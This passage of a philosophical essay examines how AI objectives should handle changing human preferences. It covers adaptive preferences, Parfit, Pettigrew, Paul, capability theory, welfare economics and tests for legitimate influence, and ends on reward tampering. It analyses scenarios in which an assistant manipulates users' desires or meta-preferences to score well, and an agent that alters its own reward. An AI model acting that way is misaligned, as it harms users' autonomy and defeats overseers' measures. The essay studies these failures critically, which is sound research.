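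LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, explains that Elster was describing an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. A Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want less is doing something different. The fable also does not distinguish a false belief from a change of taste. Tasting one grape would correct the fox if he wrongly believes they are sour, but if he has lost his taste for grapes, he is making no mistake, and a theory that counts satisfied desires gives no grounds for objecting.

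Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes Elster's charge that adaptive preferences are not autonomous from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's concern that adaptation can hide deprivation. Sen wrote of beggars, landless labourers and subdued housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so that their hardship barely shows when welfare is measured by happiness or desire. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. A programme that allocated treatment by reported health would have passed over the widows.

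Nussbaum met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. The demands they made afterwards were therefore also a product of outside influence. If we trust those demands more than their earlier resignation, we can't justify this simply by saying that one was influenced and the other wasn't.

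The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended many adaptive preferences in 2009. People constantly fit their wants to their options, and often they are right to. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love choreography has no reason to distrust her new ambition because the injury prompted it. On Bruckner's account, a preference gives a person a reason to act if she endorses it on reflection. He concedes that not just any reflection will do, and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. He rejects the objection that someone who keeps her aspirations very low to avoid disappointment is wasting her life, however warmly she endorses them.

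Elster and Bruckner conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly answer different questions. One is how a person should live with the options she has, and the other is what options she should be given. If the dancer's knee will never heal, a friend should help her with choreography. But if an operation could heal it, her new love of choreography is a poor reason for a hospital to refuse her the operation. An AI system may have to answer both questions at once, since it can advise people and also help determine their options. If its objective is to satisfy people's wants, it can avoid the expense of providing what they want by waiting until they stop wanting it.

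### Adding up desires or judging a whole life

Derek Parfit looked for a version of the desire theory that would not count every satisfied desire as a benefit. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he distinguished *summative* theories from *global* ones. A summative theory adds up all of a person's desires about her life, counting fulfilled ones as positive and unfulfilled ones as negative, in proportion to their strength. A global theory counts only her preferences about her life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole.

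In his main example, someone injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You have plenty of the drug, so you can always satisfy the desire at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before. You would prefer not to become addicted, and you would always regret it, but these desires are weaker than the morning cravings.

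Suppose, with invented numbers, that your frustrated wish not to become addicted counts as −200, each day's regret as −1 and each day's satisfied craving as +3. Each day then adds 2, so according to a summative theory the addiction benefits you overall from the 101st day. The same kind of calculation made converting Bob worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

Parfit finds the conclusion implausible. He considers ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have, but someone in great pain would also prefer not to have the desire for it to end, so that desire would be ignored too. A global theory avoids both results. You prefer a life without the addiction, even after taking the morning cravings into account.

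Parfit also compares fifty years of an extremely good life with a much longer life in which each day is barely worth living. If we add up daily satisfactions, the drab life has the higher total if it is long enough. But Parfit thinks he would globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he had.

Consulting global preferences works well as long as a person would have the same ones in either life, but Parfit recognised that she might not. In his example, he can spend an evening at a party or at home reading *King Lear*, and he would be glad of his choice either way. If we counted only the preferences he had in the evening he actually spent, whichever alternative he chose would be better. Parfit therefore counts the preferences he would have in both alternatives and compares their strength. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, staying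 at home gives him the better evening.

This comparison doesn't settle Alice's case, because worried Alice and soothed Alice would each prefer their own history by 6 points. It favours converting Bob, because over three steps the original Bob prefers inaction by 330 points, while the believer prefers exposure by 600.

Parfit can answer the case of Bob, because his desire theories appeal to informed preferences and the believing Bob is misinformed. But this answer doesn't work for Alice if her two selves know the same facts, or for a drug that makes people addicted and strongly glad of it without deceiving them. Asking people about their preferences over whole lives prevents an optimiser from gaining by creating cravings, but the optimiser can still gain by changing what kind of life people want.

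### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he argues that a person in this position should treat herself as a collective, made up of past, present and future selves with different values. She then ranks her options by a weighted average of their utilities:

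$$U(\xi) = \alpha_{\text{past}}\,u_{\text{past}}(\xi) + \alpha_{\text{now}}\,u_{\text{now}}(\xi) + \alpha_{\text{future}}\,u_{\text{future}}(\xi)$$

The weights $\alpha$ add up to 1. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to emigrate, and her selves score the two lives out of ten (the numbers are invented). The future self in each row is the one she would become in that life.

| Life | Past self | Present self | Future self |
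|---|---|---|---|
| She stays | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| She emigrates | 2 | 5 | 9 |

If the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, staying is worth $0.8 + 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.8$ and emigrating is worth $0.2 + 2.5 + 3.6 = 6.3$, so she should go. If her scores stay the same but she gives her past self 0.3 and her future self 0.2, staying is worth 6.4 and emigrating 4.9, so she should stay.

The proposal makes the compromise explicit. Putting all the weight on the present self is roughly equivalent to initial reward, and putting it all on the last self is roughly equivalent to final reward. Like real-time reward, the proposal needs a common scale for the selves' utilities.

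A deeper objection is that the weights are values too, and may change along with a person's other values. A woman who emigrates might come to think she owed more loyalty to her younger self, and conclude by her new weights that she should have stayed. If we judge by her present weights, her present self has more authority than the formula suggests.

The selves could instead choose the weights together. Suppose the present self would give 0.8 to herself and 0.2 to her future self, while the future self would give 0.3 to the present self and 0.7 to herself. If we average these opinions, use the result as the new weights and repeat, the weights converge to 0.6 for the present self and 0.4 for the future self. This stops the regress, but it gives more weight to a self who defers less to the other. If the future self kept 0.9 for herself, she would end up with two thirds of the weight. An AI system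 that could influence who she became would then gain by making her less willing to defer, as well as contented.

### Experiences that nobody can assess beforehand

Pettigrew's calculation requires an estimate of what the future self will value. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often cannot get one. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise, and also change her core preferences. Paul's examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

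People normally judge an option by imagining what it would be like to live through it. Paul says this fails for transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, because the person lacks the experience she would need to imagine them. Other parents can describe their lives, and surveys can measure their average satisfaction, but neither shows in enough detail what parenthood would be like for her. She therefore can't assign a utility to becoming a parent, which the usual calculation requires. Even if she could, she would still have to decide whether her present or future preferences mattered more.

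Paul suggests that she should instead ask how much she values discovering what the new life is like. Critics find this unsatisfactory, partly because a person who chooses a life for the sake of discovery still ignores most of what she will do in that life.

Another reply is that she can know how good an experience will be without knowing what it will feel like. Someone who has never had a kidney stone can learn from other people that she should avoid one. She can also treat her future values as uncertain. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would score parenthood at 9 and a 40 per cent chance that she would score it at 3, her estimate is $0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 3 = 6.6$. This seems a good answer to the claim that no rational estimate is possible, though Paul would object that a person who relies on statistics for such a choice isn't choosing authentically. Better predictions,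 including an AI system's, would improve the estimate but would not determine which self's score should count.

The person also can't settle the question by waiting to see whether she approves. Pettigrew discusses a concern that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised in 2019 about nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. A common test of a nudge is whether the people nudged judge it to have been good for them. If the nudge leads to a transformative experience, they may approve of it only because it changed their values. Pettigrew proposes replacing this test with one based on his weighted average, so that selves who existed before the nudge also count. In Alice's case, the test would include her self from before the assistant soothed her, as well as her soothed self.

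### The order of events

All of these methods are compatible with the assumption that a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments. David Velleman rejected that assumption in "Well-Being and Time" (1991). He compared a life that begins in misery and gets better with one that begins well and gets worse. Even if both lives contained the same total well-being, moment by moment, he thought most people would judge the improving life to be better.

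Habit formation could support a similar conclusion, since a person used to little will enjoy each improvement. Velleman's claim is different, because he assumes that the value of each moment already includes all such feelings. In another of his examples, a couple have ten troubled years, then either divorce and soon marry other people happily, or work through their troubles and become happy together. The later years may feel equally good in both lives, but the early struggle is the foundation of the later happiness only if they stay together. Later events can therefore change the value of earlier ones by changing their meaning.

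The objective $U(\xi)$ must therefore depend on how events are related, not only on how good each moment was. One objection is that memory and hope largely explain our intuitions about these examples. People who saved their marriage look back on the bad years with pride, and once we count that pride among the good moments, the totals are no longer equal. Velleman's supporters can stipulate that the totals are equal, but it is hard to be sure that our intuitions reflect the stipulation.

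Velleman's view offers some protection against manipulation, because an assistant can't improve someone's past by telling her a flattering story about it. What matters is whether her struggles really led to something. But two observers can agree on every event and still disagree about what led to what, or about whether a divorce was a failure or an escape. If the assistant asks the woman herself, it needs a rule for choosing between the answers she would give at different times.

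### What welfare economics offers

When Carl Christian von Weizsäcker wrote his 1971 paper on changing tastes, he hoped to find a stable preference behind them. In his model, what a person wants today depends on what she consumed yesterday. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman with a fixed income buys two cups of coffee a week plus half as many as she bought the week before:

$$x_t = 2 + 0.5\,x_{t-1}$$

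If she starts with none, she buys 2, then 3, then 3.5, approaching 4. If she starts with 10, she buys 7, then 5.5, and also approaches 4. Her tastes change every week, but they settle in the same place wherever she starts. An economist can repeat this for other prices and incomes. With two goods and suitable conditions, the settled purchases look like those of someone with one unchanging utility function, which could then serve as her long-run preference.

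Robert Pollak showed in 1976 that such a function exists only in special cases when there are more than two goods. He also denied that it measures welfare, since a person may settle into a habit without being any better off. The approach also fails if tastes can settle into more than one stable pattern, as with the office staff who kept their norm about evening messages after the bonus that spread it had ended.

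In later work, von Weizsäcker considered chains of improvements. A person who is used to A may prefer B, and once she is used to B she may prefer C. C then counts as an improvement on A, even if she would have refused to move there directly. This suits some of the cases that concerned Sen and Nussbaum. A woman who sees no point in schooling may agree to one literacy class and later want a whole education. But a patient optimiser could also lead someone, through steps she welcomes, into a life that would have appalled her at the start. The method excludes chains that return to A, because they would make A an improvement on itself, but it doesn't exclude chains that lead to a bad life.

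Other economic results, such as the first welfare theorem, take preferences as given. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates it for an economy in which AI systems act for people and influence them. One added condition is that nobody can unilaterally manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or preference formation unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it.

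Perrier's example is a firm that sells a cheap AI service and also uses technology that shapes its customers' attention and preferences. The market for the service clears, but no price reflects the effect on customers. Economists call an unpriced effect on others, such as pollution, an externality. The market outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. As with pollution, the remedy would be a corrective price or a regulation.

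To set that price, a regulator must know how much the manipulation harmed each customer. Perrier assumes a welfare function for each person and holds that satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent to satisfying one the person formed herself. This view is plausible, but Perrier assumes this standard of harm rather than deriving it. A regulator who measured the harm by the customers' new preferences might find none, and could even conclude that the firm deserved a subsidy.

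Under the conditions of the second welfare theorem, a government can achieve a particular efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Perrier (2026), in a companion paper also called *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that this takes time. The government calculates prices and transfers from people's current preferences and pays the transfers before people trade. If an AI system changes someone's preferences after she receives her money but before she spends it, she may buy something other than what the government planned.

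In Perrier's definition, a *manipulation externality* occurs when one party's action changes how another person's history produces her preferences. The change must make her strictly prefer another bundle she can afford to the one she planned, and no price, transfer or right may account for it. The definition excludes changes that come from her own learning or from public information, and changes that leave the planned bundle the best she can afford.

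This last exclusion makes sense for the theorem, because she will still buy what the plan intended. But it also exempts the kind of influence that worried Sen. If the plan allots a poor woman very little, and an assistant persuades her to want nothing more, she will choose her allotted share and the plan will work. The definition counts the change as benign because it doesn't disrupt the plan, whether or not it is good for her.

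Perrier's conditions help locate where an argument from market efficiency fails. They are necessary only for the standard proof of the second theorem, so there may be other ways to support the same outcome. An AI system with several conflicting sets of preferences would also need a publicly specified rule for which set counts in each context. The rule must be stable enough for the theorem to apply, but the theorem doesn't determine which rule to adopt.

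### Measuring experience instead

A hedonist would stop asking people what they prefer and measure how they feel. If $h$ is how good a moment feels, the objective becomes

$$U(\xi) = \sum_t h(s_t, \theta_t)$$

This formula contains no preferences, which is an advantage in some of the earlier cases. Under it, Parfit's addict gains nothing from her injections, because they are neither pleasant nor painful, and the disenchanted poet's misery counts however much he once wanted to be a poet. People also adapt only partly to misfortunes such as disability, so their feelings remain some evidence of hardship even after they have stopped complaining.

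But an optimiser can still act on the evaluative state $\theta$, because it remains in the formula. Suppose that treating an illness costs 30 and improves a patient's feelings by 3 points, while a consoling conversation costs 1 and improves them by 2. With a budget of 30 and many such patients, the optimiser will console 30 of them and treat none. It would do even better with a harmless drug that made people cheerful whatever happened. A preference-based objective could count people's advance objections to the drug, but this one counts an objection only to the extent that it feels bad, and the drug would remove that feeling.

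A committed hedonist accepts this and asks what is wrong with a life that feels wonderful. In 1974 Robert Nozick answered with the experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just experience doing them. The hedonist can reply that this refusal is only another preference, perhaps a fear of the unfamiliar, and that the people in the tank would have no complaints. Soothed Alice has no complaints either, so anyone who thinks her contentment doesn't settle the matter already has some sympathy with Nozick.

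It's also doubtful that measuring experience gets rid of preferences. Parfit argues that the pleasures of drinking when thirsty, listening to music and solving a problem share no distinctive feeling, and that they are pleasures because people want them while having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Ranking his states by pleasantness implies that he made a mistake. We can avoid that conclusion by ranking them by what he wanted to experience, but then the ranking depends on a preference again. Parfit also mentions drugs that remove the dislike of a pain but leave the sensation unchanged. We count these as effective painkillers, which suggests that changing someone's attitude to a feeling is sometimes what she needs.

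### Capabilities and objective goods

An objective list avoids this problem because its goods count towards a person's welfare however she feels about them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. The possible evils he lists include being deceived and being manipulated. If an assistant were scored by such a list, manipulating Alice would lower its score, however pleased she was afterwards.

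Sen and Nussbaum assess what people are able to do and to be, a standard that leaves people more freedom. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. A system that promotes these capabilities would make sure the widows near Calcutta could see a doctor, without forcing treatment on anyone who refused it. Persuading the widows that they felt fine would not raise the system's score.

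*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* develops this approach for economies with very capable AI. It defines the value of an institution or technology as the difference it makes to people's lasting capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise, taking into account who benefits. Some capabilities have critical thresholds, and gains elsewhere can't compensate for pushing a person below one. The paper deliberately gives no equation, on the grounds that people should make the normative choices openly before anyone formalises them. That order is reasonable, but nobody can yet check what an optimiser would do with the theory.

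After the assistant has soothed Alice, she can still buy and eat vegetables, but she no longer wants to. The capability approach therefore gives us grounds to object only if its list includes the capability to form and revise one's own view of a good life, which Nussbaum includes under the name of practical reason. But measuring that capability requires a way to tell an independent change of mind from an induced one, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

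The greater difficulty is justifying the standard to people who reject it. Parfit describes a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, although he could do important mathematics. A list that includes achievement implies that he would be better off doing the mathematics, even if he fully understands both lives and would hate being a mathematician. Likewise, a religious community may value obedience above independence, even if the list ranks independence highly. In the terms of the eight rules, the list is a privileged standard $\theta^*$, and it locks in the views of whoever wrote it.

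Defenders of such lists often point out that people who gain a capability, such as reading, rarely want to lose it. This is good evidence when they have tried both lives and understand both. But like final reward, this argument relies on the judgement of people whom the change has altered, and the believing Bob also doesn't want to go back.

Parfit ends with a compromise, in which a person's good consists of having worthwhile things and strongly wanting them. Being content without an education would not be worth much on its own, and neither would having an education one hates. This fits many people's intuitions about resignation and forced improvement. It also gives an optimiser a new reason to change people. If Diana has access to exercise but doesn't want it, the system can complete the good by making her want it. The compromise would approve of that change but not of Bob's conversion,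 as many people would, because it includes a judgement that exercise is worthwhile and believing false theories is not.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather not base AI systems on a theory of welfare that some users reject. They argue that preferences change too much with time and context to be the target for a general-purpose assistant, and propose that everyone affected negotiate standards appropriate to the assistant's role. People who disagree about the good life may well agree that an assistant shouldn't manipulate them. But adapted preferences also affect what people negotiate for, so the women in Andhra Pradesh might once have signed an agreement that left out clean water.

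## Telling acceptable from unacceptable preference change

People who negotiate an assistant's standards can ask where each other's preferences came from. If villagers accept dirty water only because they have never seen a clean supply, that is a reason to give their acceptance less weight, whatever one's view of a good life. A developer could judge an AI system's influence in the same way, by how it changed a person's preferences instead of by what the person ends up wanting.

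A ban on all influence would rule out teaching, therapy and friendship, although it would be simpler than separating acceptable influence from unacceptable. If an assistant avoided every topic on which it might change someone's mind, advertisers would still influence that person on those topics.

### Four tests and a pair of cases

Hannah eats meat and gives it little thought. In one history, she takes an evening class in ethics. Her teacher assigns the best essays for and against eating animals, marks her work on its reasoning, and would be just as pleased with a good defence of eating meat. In another history, she joins a discussion group led by a skilled manipulator. He flatters her, shows her slaughterhouse films late at night when she is too tired to argue, discourages her from seeing friends who eat meat, and gets her to make a pledge in front of everyone. A year later, she is a contented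 vegetarian in both histories, so if the manipulator wronged her and the teacher didn't, her new preference can't explain the difference.

Here are four tests that might pick out the difference:

| Test | The change is acceptable if |
|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | Hannah agreed to it before it began |
| Endorsement afterwards | Hannah judges, once it is over, that it was good for her |
| Agreement with meta-preferences | It fits Hannah's preferences about which preferences to have and how they should change |
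| A sound process | It leaves Hannah able to reason about the matter and to stop or reverse the change |

Taken literally, a consent test rules out both the class and the group. Hannah never agreed to become a vegetarian, and nobody knew that she would when she enrolled in the class. Requiring only that she agree to take part would allow both, since she agreed to attend the class and to join the group. The test separates the two cases only if her consent has to cover the methods. The teacher could hand out the reading list and the marking scheme on the first evening without spoiling the course, but the manipulator's methods would probably stop working if he announced them.

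This stricter version of consent works well for drugs. It distinguishes a woman who agrees to a change of outlook by taking an antidepressant, knowing what it does, from one whose brother hides it in her tea. But it would also rule out most of the ways friends change each other, because friends don't explain in advance what effect they will have.

A person can also consent to each step of a change that they would never have agreed to as a whole. Suppose someone offers a gentle man a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more willing to kill. He accepts, which makes him slightly readier to accept the next pill. After enough pills, he may become someone he would have refused to become at the start.

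Hannah's endorsement afterwards does not separate the cases, since she is glad of the change in both. Carroll and colleagues interpret Pettigrew's alternative as a stronger test, under which people must agree both before and after a nudge that it was beneficial. They describe ParetoUD, which requires approval under every standard, as a generalisation of this test to long sequences of actions. If Hannah would have rejected a vegetarian life at the start, her teacher fails the stronger test along with the manipulator. A better test might be to tell her exactly how the change happened and then ask her again whether she endorses it. She would learn little new about the class, but learning why the films always came so late might make her feel used, or she might thank the manipulator for doing what was needed to change her mind.

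Meta-preferences are a better test. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people care about which of their desires move them to act, as when an addict wishes he did not want the drug. Hannah might want to change her mind only for reasons she could explain to a friend. A change through the class would meet that condition, but one through the group would not. She could hold this preference without ever having thought about meat, so it covers changes she could not have consented to individually.

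A model can include such wishes if, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, its reward function also scores changes of evaluative state:

$$R_\theta(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

Hannah could then give a low score to a step in which tiredness changes her mind and a high score to one in which an argument does, even if she ends up with the same view. The test is weak because many people have no settled wishes of this kind, and some have wishes that stop them from changing their views. A man whose parents taught him that doubt is a sin may want never to question his faith. The test would then give a preacher who keeps books away from him a higher score than a teacher who lends him one.

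The process test depends on the state the change left Hannah in. After the class, she knows the arguments on both sides and still sees her old friends, while the group has taken most of this from her. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes rhetoric, which tries to convince an audience for some purpose, from Socratic philosophical inquiry. It presents Socratic inquiry as the only general model so far of changing someone's view while preserving their autonomy. That seems too narrow, because people come to love a city or a kind of music with hardly any argument and remain just as free.

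Hannah can't restore her old preference exactly, because she can't unlearn what she now knows about slaughterhouses, so a reasonable test of reversibility would require only that she can reconsider the change and act on her new conclusion. Even this is sometimes too strict. An addict may ask a clinic to keep him for two weeks even if he begs to leave, and he may be right to ask. The process test therefore works best as a default that people can relax for a limited time by giving informed consent.

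### Ammann's account of legitimate value change

In *Premise one* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable. The essay opens her series on AI alignment, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, in which she adds that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. She concludes that these systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She makes the same argument in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*.

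She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes an institution's procedures, so a legitimate government can still pass bad laws. She looks at procedure because a change in values also changes the standard for judging the result.

Two of her examples end in a love of jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. On this account, the important differences are how far each of them determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up after any concert. His suspicion is what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, which rests on an incomplete grasp of something's value. It gives him grounds to pursue a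 taste he doesn't have yet.

Finley is a harder case. A recommender system serves Finley a stream of jazz videos, and within weeks Finley is obsessed, reading books on jazz and going to concerts. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the algorithm probably serves the company's revenue more than anyone's growth. It may also have made watching somewhat compulsive. But nobody coerced Finley the way the cult coerced Elsa. Ammann finds features of both acceptable and unacceptable change here and acknowledges that self-determination can't be the whole account. That leaves developers without an answer where they most need one, because cases like Finley's are far more common than cases like Elsa's.

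Her account also forbids some changes that almost everyone would welcome. Pressing a button that made everybody in the world peaceful would normally be illegitimate, since nobody affected could have slowed or stopped the change. She accepts this drawback because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse.

The second half of Ammann's claim, about preventing legitimate change, covers a failure that all four of Hannah's tests miss. The tests apply only to changes that have happened, so they would not detect an assistant that kept Hannah from ever meeting a new idea. Ammann uses John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty to explain why this is harmful. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

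The obstruction can be unintentional. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which an explicit measure of something people care about gradually crowds out the rest. For example, students and teachers may focus on what grades measure and stop noticing curiosity or wisdom. An AI system that sorts job applications by a firm's current criteria could narrow the firm's attention even more thoroughly. A human recruiter might learn from an odd application that the firm had been looking for the wrong qualities, but the system would have screened that application out. Ammann grants that explicit measures are often worth having, since it would be hard to compare a student's work in maths and history without them.

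### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, presented at a workshop on machine ethics in January 2026, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran state several of these ideas as mathematical conditions. They treat a person's layered preferences as variables that the AI system's behaviour partly controls. They also separate the system's actions from the *interaction structure*, which is how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. Training determines the actions, while designers and institutions determine the interaction structure, so in principle one can use the model to tell which of the two changed someone.

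The system tries to maximise an estimate of the person's true well-being, but only with policies that meet these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the person's layers of preference, added up over time, stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction with the history, looking back from the end, stays below a limit |
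| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have taken them, at each step and in total |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences are not expected to grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it protects her future options |

Kanwal and Tran call these conditions meta-preferences, although designers impose them and users need not hold them. They say the list is one possible set, not the uniquely correct one.

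For reflective endorsement, let $D_{\text{refl}}(\xi; \theta_T)$ be the person's dissatisfaction with the history $\xi$, judged from her evaluative state at the end. It is high if she would prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and low if she stably endorses it. The condition is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\xi; \theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the amount of dissatisfaction that designers are willing to tolerate. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure $D_{\text{refl}}$, which parts of the history count as revisable, and how to combine the layers if her values endorse the history and her immediate wants do not. They don't fix the tolerance or the final time $T$ either. The choice of $T$ can decide the result, since a patient may resent her therapy after a month and be grateful for it after a year. They mention judging over a period instead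 of at a single moment, but use a fixed time for simplicity.

One simple way to define $D_{\text{refl}}$ is as the number of points by which the best available alternative beats what happened, according to the person's final standard. If the assistant soothes Alice, she scores that history at 9 and the alternative at 3, so her dissatisfaction is zero. If it keeps refusing her requests, she stays worried and scores that history at 7 and the alternative at 1, so her dissatisfaction is again zero. Both histories pass at any positive tolerance.

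Hannah endorses both of her histories, so other conditions have to tell the teacher from the manipulator. Bounded influence compares her expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}$$

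Here $d$ measures distance, $B$ limits the total influence and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the influence at each step. Suppose Hannah's wish to avoid meat grows by 0.05 a month for a year in both histories, and would have stayed at zero otherwise. The total is $0.05 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 12) = 3.9$ for both the class and the group, so no value of $B$ can permit one and forbid the other. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline. That baseline would excuse the teacher, but it would also excuse the manipulator if designers mistook his group for a class.

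The formula also misses some influence because it compares averages. If a system were equally likely to push Hannah towards vegetarianism or away from it, and by equal amounts, the formula would give its influence as zero. Comparing all possible outcomes and their probabilities would fix this, and Carroll and colleagues define influence that way.

Requiring inner coherence may even favour the manipulator. A good ethics class can leave Hannah torn between her appetite and her conscience for months, while a fanatic feels no conflict. Epistemic integrity is a more useful condition. Even if every film is genuine, together they can give Hannah a false idea of how typical the worst slaughterhouses are. Designers can use the condition to detect this if they track that belief and have good evidence about the truth. Kanwal and Tran sensibly restrict it to factual errors, so it does not allow a system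 to correct people's morals.

Kanwal and Tran give no inequality for empowerment, which researchers usually measure by how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next. They add that a system must also avoid narrowing what the person can believe and value. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes the danger as an AI delegate that pursues a person's stated goal while gradually reducing her ability to revise it. The paper says people should be able to refuse, leave, revise their goals, and help govern the systems that structure their choices.

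Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing people with how they would develop without intervention fails when that development is harmful, as in addiction. A system might then have to intervene to preserve a person's agency. For now, their framework is more useful as a list of choices that designers have to defend than as a training objective.

### The same problem one level up

The original difficulty was that an optimiser can change the person who judges its results. Under a test of legitimacy, someone has to judge whether the change was acceptable instead of whether the result is good, and the optimiser may be able to change that judgement too.

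Let $M_\theta(\xi)$ be 1 if a person in evaluative state $\theta$ thinks that the changes in history $\xi$ came about acceptably, and 0 if she doesn't. Worried Alice might think that nobody should talk her out of her fears, while soothed Alice might think that anxious people need exactly that. If $\xi$ is the history in which the assistant soothes her, then

$$M_{\theta_0}(\xi) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad M_{\theta_T}(\xi) = 1$$

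The assistant can pass a test based on her final state by changing what she thinks of being soothed. A test based on her initial state locks in whatever she first believed about how people should change, including what her upbringing or a cult taught her. The choice between final and initial reward therefore recurs for meta-preferences. Adding a further standard for judging changes in her meta-preferences does not end the regress, because that standard would also be part of $\theta$.

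The assistant can influence Alice's consent even if she gives it before a change, because she uses the assistant every day and what it did in March can affect what she agrees to in April. The process test doesn't depend on her approval, but someone must still decide what counts as being able to reason. If Alice decides, the assistant can influence her answer, and if the designer decides, the test rests on a privileged standard.

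Some people would stop the regress by appealing to a person's deepest values, which they think she would never want to change. Everything else that changes would then be a means to those values, so they would be the standard for judging whether it had changed well. But people often can't tell which of their values are deepest, and converts sometimes give up convictions they once thought they would die for.

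### Replies to the regress

The economist David George faced the same objection to his 2001 theory of welfare, which was based on second-order preferences. According to Carroll and colleagues, he replied that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that even when second-order preferences change, they can still support a judgement of welfare so long as they don't change together with the first-order ones. Once soothed, Alice might enjoy her burgers and still say that the assistant shouldn't have talked her out of worrying. Some users likewise regretted sending messages Claude had drafted. George's reply is good for ordinary life, but it is weaker against an optimiser that has to pass a test of meta-preferences, because that optimiser gains by changing both together.

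Another reply is that we can rule out some processes without ranking their results. A court can exclude a confession that the police obtained by torture before it decides whether the suspect is guilty, and without asking whether he now approves of the torture. A developer could likewise forbid an assistant to lie to people, exploit their exhaustion or cut them off from their friends, whether this would turn them into vegetarians or meat-eaters. The assistant can't make these methods acceptable by changing what Hannah thinks of them.

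A list of forbidden methods is still a moral choice, but people who disagree about meat can agree on it, so it needs much less consensus than a theory of welfare. But it covers only methods that somebody has thought of, and a system may learn others in training, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did. It would also leave Finley's case undecided.

Outsiders can also check whether a change is reversible, which doesn't require the changed person to approve of it. They can see whether Hannah can leave the group, whether she still meets people who disagree with her, and what happens to her views after a month away. They can also compare how she responds to strong and weak arguments. This is more informative than counting how often she changes her mind. A low count can be misleading, because someone who has studied a subject for years is rightly hard to move.

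Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of newcomers change their minds after a strong argument against their view and 10 per cent after a weak one. If the figures after a good class are 25 and 2 per cent, the students have become more discerning. If both figures are 3 per cent after a year in the manipulator's group, its members have stopped responding to reasons. Researchers could run the test on both vegetarians and meat-eaters, but they would still have to decide which arguments are strong. That is much easier for claims about slaughterhouses than for claims about what animals are owed.

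The manipulator can't pass this check just by making Hannah grateful to him, so the check answers the regress objection in her case, but only while the people who run it are independent of him. An assistant that most of a society uses may have influenced those people too, so researchers would need to record how people respond to arguments before the assistant becomes that common.

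## Ways of specifying objectives under preference change

Tests of how people respond to arguments can show that an assistant has damaged their judgement, but only after the damage has happened. A developer would rather start with an objective that doesn't reward it.

### Removing the gain from influence

One approach lets a system affect people but tries to ensure that it gains nothing by changing their standards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) addresses a related problem, in which systems can alter their own reward function or the feedback that trains it. In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that change the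 rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner uses these tiles to make rocks and diamonds equally rewarding and collects both.

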